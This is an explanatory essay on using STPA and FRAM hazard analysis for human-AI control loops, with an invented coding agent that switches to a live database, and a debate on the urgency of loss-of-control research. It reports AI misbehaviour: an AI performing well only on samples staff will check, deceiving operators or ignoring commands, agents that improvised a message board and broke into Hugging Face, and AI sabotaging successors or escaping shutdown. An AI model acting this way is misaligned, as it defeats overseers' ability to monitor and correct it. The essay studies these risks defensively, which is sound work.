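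The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, probably crashed for a similar reason. Engineers expected its landing legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software took the signals for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) treats a case like this as a wrong process model in a computer instead of a person.

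Analysing a system's parts separately works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and are not linked by feedback. A person and a machine that continually adapt to each other meet none of these conditions.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, set out an alternative in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as keeping a system within limits. Air traffic controllers, for example, have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. A broken radio could make them fail, but so could a late report, a misunderstanding or two controllers who each think the other is handling a flight.

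Chin and colleagues define control more broadly than this, as the ability to set and achieve goals. Aircraft that never take off stay a safe distance apart, but they don't get passengers to their destinations. Analysts can account for this by also counting a failed journey as a loss.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the model's procedure for finding hazards. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. They list the control actions that would be unsafe and trace how each could arise.

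### A programmer and a coding agent

An invented example shows the steps. A programmer at an online shop asks an AI coding agent to write and test a program that removes duplicate customer records. The shop has a live database and a test copy. The agent can read files and edit settings by itself, but needs the programmer's approval to change a database.

The loss to prevent is the permanent loss of customers' records. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the agent is deleting live records that the shop can't restore". A careless programmer is one possible cause of this hazard, not a hazard itself. Negating the hazard gives the constraint that the agent must never delete live records that the shop can't restore.

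The control loop runs from the programmer to the agent to the database and back. The programmer sets the agent's task, approves or rejects its commands, can give it standing permission for one type of command, and can stop it. The agent changes the database and sends the programmer proposed commands, explanations and test results. The programmer's manager sets the deadline and the approval rules, and sees how many tasks the programmer has finished.

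Analysts check the feedback by asking what each controller needs to know to do their job:

| What the programmer needs to know | What the approval window displays |
|---|---|
| What the command does | The command and the agent's explanation |
| Which database it will change | Nothing |
| Whether that database has a recent backup | Nothing |

Two gaps are already visible, though nobody in the example has made a mistake. The next step is to look for unsafe actions of four types:

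| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The programmer doesn't stop the agent when it is deleting live records that have no backup |
| Provided when harmful | The programmer approves a deletion when the agent is connected to the live database, which has no recent backup |
| Mistimed or out of order | The programmer approves a planned clean-up of the live database before its backup has finished |
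| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The programmer leaves a standing permission to delete records in force after the work on the test copy has ended |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because the same approval would be harmless on the test copy. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, but a list built from them can still be incomplete, because an analyst who never imagines that the agent might switch databases will not write the second entry.

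The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as a standing permission. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside an AI company and leaves the column for this type blank for all seven control actions it considers, including changes to permissions. It does cover much the same danger under timing, where it lists "changes permissions too late".

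### From an unsafe approval to a design requirement

The programmer in the second entry may not have read the request, but a careful programmer could make the same mistake. At 10:00 the agent starts work on the test copy of the database. At 10:20 the copy stops responding, so the agent edits a settings file, which it is allowed to do without approval, and connects to the live database. At 10:40 it asks to delete 3,000 duplicates. The text of the command is the same for either database. The programmer checks the logic, finds it correct for the test data and approves. In the live data, some of the supposed duplicates are different people at the same address.

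The programmer's process model contained the wrong database. The agent had permission to edit the file, the command worked, and the programmer followed the approval rule. Reading the command more carefully would not have helped. This resembles mode confusion in a cockpit. A computer could also find it by comparing a state diagram of the agent with one of the programmer's process model, if someone had included the change of database among the possible events.

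The programmer must therefore be able to see which database a command will change before approving it. The approval window should take this from the connection, not from the agent's explanation, which may be wrong. An approval should also lapse if the connection changes before the command runs.

Programmers may learn to ignore the label, much as pilots pay little attention to their mode displays. A stronger design would withhold the live database password from the agent while it works on the test copy. This blocks the mistake whatever the programmer believes, but someone then has to grant access for real repairs, and analysts need to examine that action too.

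Analysts must also consider safe actions that fail to prevent harm. The programmer may press "stop" in time, but the agent may have started a separate process that keeps deleting records. Carlucci and colleagues include this possibility in their analysis. It leads to a different requirement: stopping the agent must also stop everything it has started.

### Applying STAMP and STPA to AI systems

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wanted to give analysts prompts for the last step. They took a simple loop in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, and asked how the AI could contribute to the failure of each part. Their factors include:

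| Part of the loop | How control could fail |
|---|---|
| The person's decisions | Rules are missing or vague; the organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off; managers relax safeguards after a quiet period; the AI acts too fast |
| The person's process model | The AI has a different goal from the intended one; tests misjudge its abilities; its behaviour changes after an update or in new conditions; it deceives people |
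| The system containing the AI | The AI ignores commands or follows only some of them |
| The channels between them | Commands or feedback are late, wrong or missing; the AI makes a genuine command look like an impostor's |

They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in suspects' chats, while staff check samples of its work. In one scenario, staff add a keyword and the AI's overall accuracy falls. In another, the AI predicts which chats they will check and performs well only on those. In a third, the AI refuses to flag a common term because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. Forcing it to obey would increase the danger, so a hazard analyst can't treat every refusal as unsafe.

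Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use, but they had built it themselves and the agency was hypothetical. They did not compare it with other methods or with analysts working without it. They also left out systems with several AI agents, AI that helps the controller, layers of management and every phase except operation. The shop would fall outside their loop if the programmer used another AI to summarise the agent's requests. They leave open whether the approach could work for AI more intelligent than people.

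Carlucci and colleagues covered more of the organisation by reconstructing a typical AI company from public documents. One unsafe action they identified is a safety team shutting down an agent only after it has done harm. The cause might be a slow decision procedure or a delayed signal. In the public documents that give a figure, people review a flagged interaction about 30 minutes after it ends.

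They also used a related method, STECA, to look for missing controllers in companies' published safety frameworks. The frameworks named an executive-level team that could allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who could restrict its use. The companies may still have such a person, and an outside auditor could find out by asking who can order a pause and what information that person receives.

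### How normal variation combines

The shop could also lose records on a day when everyone's work is within its usual range. Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, to study such cases. Analysts list the activities that make up the work and describe each by up to six aspects. For "approve a command", these might be:

- **Input:** the agent's request
- **Output:** the programmer's decision
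- **Precondition:** a finished backup
- **Resource:** the programmer's attention
- **Control:** the company's approval rules
- **Time:** the deadline

The output of one activity can be the input, precondition or another aspect of the next. Analysts then ask how each output normally varies and what happens when several vary together. The shop's backup sometimes finishes late, the programmer sometimes approves quickly, and the agent sometimes gives a short explanation. If each happened independently on one day in ten, all three would happen together on one day in 1,000. But a sale could cause all three, because heavy traffic slows the backup and everyone is in a hurry. They could then happen together on as many as one day in ten.

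An STPA table already lists an approval given before the backup has finished. FRAM helps explain why this could happen on an ordinary busy day, when no part is broken and nobody has made an obviously bad decision.

In the AI company, Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns of this kind. Permissions, monitoring and review may all weaken together, because the same pressures for speed affect them. When the company installs a new model, monitors that staff adjusted for the old one may suddenly be poorly matched to the new one. Agents' code and tests may gradually become the standard by which people judge later code. Reviewers may read the agent's explanation first and then look for confirmation in the code.

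These are hypotheses about how the company might lose control. The company could test the last one by planting faults in some changes and giving half the reviewers the code before the explanation. FRAM analysts are supposed to watch how people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because it is wrong for AI agents. The method does not cover an agent that deliberately works around the controls.

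### Simulators, accident reports and usage logs

STPA and FRAM produce possible hazards. To learn whether people really encounter them, researchers need other evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How many people handle the same rare event | Real stakes, long-term habits and events nobody thought to include |
| Accident report | How technical, human and organisational causes combined in one real case | How often the same conditions did no harm |
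| Usage logs | What people do in thousands of ordinary cases | What they believed, and harm that happened elsewhere |

In a simulator, the shop could switch the agent to an imitation of the live database and count how many programmers notice. But small omissions in a simulator can change what people do. At the University of Graz, the pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. Leveson and Thomas explain that the simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops. Without this feedback, pilots braked harder and for longer. Training the pilots or strengthening the pedals would not have fixed the cause.

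Logs would record how quickly programmers approve commands and how long they leave permissions in force, but not which database a programmer had in mind when approving a command. An investigator could ask after an accident, but by then the programmer would know what the command had done, which may affect what they remember. Accident investigators also rarely study the days when a programmer approved the same kind of command without an accident.

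Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies regularly report how much agent activity they monitor, how quickly they respond to alerts, how much code each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the permission rules exist and how old they are. The age of exceptions would help reveal permissions that people have left in force too long. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because the details could help attackers.

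### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in each of the many comparisons made so far, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found and more, at much lower cost. In some cases, analysts examined a system without being told about an accident it had been in, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is a demanding test because it checks the method against a real accident. But Leveson developed STPA and Thomas teaches it, and they don't say in their handbook how many such tests there were.

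Results from other studies are more mixed. In a 2015 experiment by Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, 21 students analysed three systems, including train doors and anti-lock brakes. They found more software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or failure modes and effects analysis, but STPA took these beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied STPA and failure modes and effects analysis to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results from both. Mylius (2025) concluded in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss.

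A longer list of hazards is not necessarily better, because some entries may be trivial or impossible, and analysts might not produce the same list again. Adam Hulme and colleagues (2022) had people repeat their analyses and compared the results with a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods they studied, but its reliability and validity were only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

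Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts might draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. They argue that STPA at least records the analysts' judgements so that others can check them. This is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion, but a checker may overlook the same thing as the analyst. Two teams could work separately and compare their lists, though this would double the cost.

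The choice of losses also depends on who is doing the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues took the company's point of view and left harm to society to a separate, higher-level analysis. A company that followed their example might protect its code without examining whether its products harm users.

### Probabilities and changing systems

STPA does not estimate probabilities. Analysts assume the worst conditions and include an unsafe action even if a safeguard would normally catch it. This stops them from dismissing a danger too early, but can leave them with more scenarios than they can handle. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and group them into about 30. They did not rank these, because public information was not enough to judge how likely or severe each would be.

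The numbers that older methods produce can be misleading. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

After using STPA to identify what to measure, the shop could collect data and estimate some probabilities. Suppose its logs show that the agent switches to the live database in one session in 500, and three in five programmers in the simulator approve the deletion anyway. With 1,000 sessions a month, the shop should expect about one such approval a month.

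Analysts must also be able to draw who controls what, which is a harder problem. A diagram based on the plan for OpenAI's security tests, for example, would have left out the message board that the agents improvised before they attacked Hugging Face. Once staff had noticed the messages, an analyst could have added the board to the diagram and asked what the agents might do together.

Analysts should therefore redraw the diagram when the company changes the model, grants new permissions or discovers an unexpected channel. They can't redraw it for every connection that agents may create and abandon within minutes. For such systems, limits that work however the agents organise themselves, such as withholding passwords or cutting off the network, are more dependable. Engineers still have to test these limits, because agents may find a way through them, as OpenAI's agents did.

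## Why the analysis is called urgent, and the case against

Some researchers call the study of human-machine systems urgent because AI systems can change faster than analysts can redraw their diagrams. Others expect institutions to have time to learn from experience, as airlines did.

The sum that tells a reviewer whether a check is worth making also works for research. A research programme is worth its cost *k* if

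p × L × c > k

where *p* is the chance that people will lose control of something important, *L* is the harm, which is much greater if they can't regain control, and *c* is the share of the harm that the research would prevent. Even worthwhile research may not be urgent, though. If a programme that starts today would prevent 20 per cent of the harm and one that starts in five years would prevent 19 per cent, it can wait. Anyone who calls the work urgent has to show that *c* falls quickly with delay.

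### The arguments for urgency

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI is changing so fast that people find it increasingly difficult to understand and control. He thinks understanding has to keep pace. Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that if AI automates AI research, its capabilities may grow faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company developing it, and society's ability to respond. Wiener likewise worried about people understanding a machine only after it has acted.

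Other researchers stress that people may be unable to undo some losses. Chan, Winter and colleagues argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that as people do less of the research themselves, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems. The co-authors include Pachocki, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, warns of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

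Safeguards also take time to build. While investigators were still studying the Uber crash in Tempe, human-factors researchers argued in The Conversation that work should begin immediately on controls over the people who design advanced AI, controls inside the AI, and controls around it, such as regulation and monitoring. Their proposed method, which resembles STPA, is to model the existing controls and how the AI is likely to behave within them, add controls where the model shows a danger, and run the model again. They didn't estimate how long this would take. Chan and colleagues say that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years. The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force in August 2024, but its duties on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, 40 months later.

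Finally, the field lacks basic concepts and data. Chin and colleagues worried that researchers were trying to solve a problem without defining control. Pedreschi and colleagues say that studies of real users are hard to reproduce because the platforms control their data. They also describe a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues in which navigation apps could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once enough drivers used them. A city that waited to measure such an effect would detect it only after many of its drivers already relied on the apps.

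### How fast AI is improving

METR measures progress by a model's task horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026 the best models had reached about 16 hours, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its existing tasks.

METR has since added much longer tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), citing figures from The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

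At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Over the 40 months that Europe's oversight duties will have taken, it would grow from one week to more than 40 years of work. No one can test this on a 40-year task, so the calculation gives as much reason to distrust long extrapolations as to worry about what they predict. A model with a one-week horizon also fails half of all week-long tasks, and an operator may not be able to tell which ones it fails.

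Progress looks slower on work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than on benchmarks. He adds that the time horizon for 80 per cent success by OpenAI's models on the company's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

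Companies report that AI writes much of their code. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Google now says it uses AI in almost all coding work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. These figures are a poor measure of who is in control, because a person may have specified every line the AI wrote or read none of them.

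Anthropic's index of research, published in September 2026, comes closer. It estimates that AI completed 1 per cent of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March, and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and its own models rated the work.

No later value of the index had appeared by late November, but an outside group had examined the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The size of the speed-up depends on the method:

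| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 times |

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, and that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff estimates as very weak evidence, partly because how fast one person works differs from how fast the company does.

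Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. His reason is plausible, but the redactions also keep outsiders from getting the data they would need to judge how urgent the problem is.

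### Whether AI research can accelerate itself

Chan and colleagues are most concerned about an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress that would have taken years happens in months or less. Better AI does more of the research, which produces still better AI. A company can run many copies of a model at once, and they estimate that one leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it now employs.

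The loop could still fade, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would not. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to reach a given capability. *Ȧ* is the rate at which efficiency improves, and *C* is the capability of the AI. The first term represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product represents the loop through AI, in which more efficient methods make AI more capable and more capable AI finds further improvements.

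Suppose the first term is 0.3. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises the speed of improvement by 0.8 per cent, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. With staff and computing power held fixed, the growth rate then falls over time. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, so that 0.8 becomes 1.6, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. (These numbers are invented.)

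Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on a standard index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9 per cent per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, while 15 per cent compounds to a fourfold gain. They think the effect has been growing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

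This doesn't contradict METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research. AI can double the speed of a company's research while the company also adds staff and computing power, but a self-sustaining acceleration would continue without those additions.

Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold has not been reached, but they estimate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months. This assumes that nothing else gets in the way and that the returns to research effort stay as high as Ho and Whitfill found in three areas of AI research. Those returns were between 1.2 and 1.9, and anything above 1 means that progress accelerates.

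Training time and computing power may well be obstacles too. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however quickly AI proposes improvements. If experiments also need more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether experiments need more. The disagreement therefore depends on bottlenecks that AI companies could measure, and Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI.

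### What the September 2026 paper asks for

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research. Companies would report any incidents to governments and outside auditors, along with how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and how they supervise it in important decisions. Independent evaluators might also test a system before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

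They also want governments to be able to slow or steer an acceleration. The options include safety conditions for further development, a limit on how fast capabilities may increase, isolated networks for risky research, and procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. Countries would develop ways to verify an agreement before they need one. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

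The remaining proposals would prepare society for the effects. They include emergency plans, better medical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks, and tools that help citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The case for requesting information is the strongest, because the data would be useful even if no explosion is coming. People who expect the bottlenecks to prevent one should also want data that could show they are right. A speed limit is harder to justify on present evidence. It could delay useful products, and regulators would need to measure capability reliably, which METR is finding harder to do.

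### Whether people are losing control now

Chin and colleagues think people can already lose some control through AI far below human level, and that losses of this kind have happened for a long time. These losses are therefore worth studying, but an old problem is urgent only if it is getting worse or is about to.

Airlines have one of the longest records of automation, and that record is evidence against urgency. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell 39-fold, halving about every nine years, while computers took over more of the flying.

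Automation is only one reason flying became safer, since engines, weather forecasts, crew training and air traffic control also improved. Airlines also have safeguards that most users of AI lack. Regulators must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and a design can stay in service for decades while pilots and engineers learn its faults. Even so, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months before regulators grounded the model worldwide. Aviation's record shows that more automation doesn't have to mean less control, but it can't show that a machine that changes every few months will become safer without similar institutions.

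Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions will have time to adapt. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and think many jobs will come to consist of supervising it.

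Their argument works well for hospitals and courts, but less well for software. The firm that He and colleagues studied doubled its developers' code output in ten months, and AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost immediately. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

Still, fast adoption doesn't prove that people are losing control. Research by He and colleagues found no fall in quality as human review declined, and if the software does what the firm wants, the firm remains in control of it in Chin and colleagues' sense. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some experts regarded the use of AI in AI research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

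### Whether the loss would be lasting

People have often recovered on a small scale, as the Norwegian doctors and Klarna did, and lost skill can return in Park and colleagues' own equations. But neither the doctors' case nor Klarna's involved a whole industry or people who had never learned the skill.

Christiano's scenario and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe are much larger, and neither has past cases to count. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI with goals its makers did not intend might sabotage the development of its successors, or keep running outside its makers' systems, where they could not easily shut it down. They also give reasons for doubt. AI may surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so in general, which would leave time to respond, and it could speed up safety research as well.

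Waiting for proof is a poor policy here because people could not learn from an irreversible loss by trial and error. But multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile, including useless ones. The argument also needs evidence that the proposed research would help.

### Whether research now would change the outcome

The historical evidence on whether people apply such research is mixed. In 2018 Uber relied on a lone safety driver, against advice that Bainbridge had published 35 years earlier. Research has a better record where someone can require its use, as aviation regulators could when they made Boeing change the 737 MAX.

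Research can also come too early. The human-factors researchers imagined a single advanced AI pursuing its task in a harmful way, such as preventing HIV by killing everyone who carries it. Controls designed for one such machine might not have covered hundreds of agents exchanging messages on an improvised board. Ashby's law, however, still applies to those agents 70 years after he published it. Early work on general principles and methods is therefore less likely to be wasted than early work on safeguards for one product.

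How much a delay would matter depends on when more powerful AI arrives, and forecasts differ by decades. The human-factors article cited estimates for human-level AI ranging from 2029 to the end of the century. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. The two questions are closely related, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from their wording. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

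A five-year study of deskilling would finish too late if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, and emergency measures such as isolated networks and the ability to stop agents would matter more. If the later dates are right, researchers have time to run long trials and discard the safeguards that fail.

Under either forecast, some data has to be collected now, such as test results from programmers who don't yet rely on AI. Such programmers may already be hard to find at companies like Anthropic. Testing would take only a few hours per person, and if it isn't done now, nobody could reconstruct the results later.
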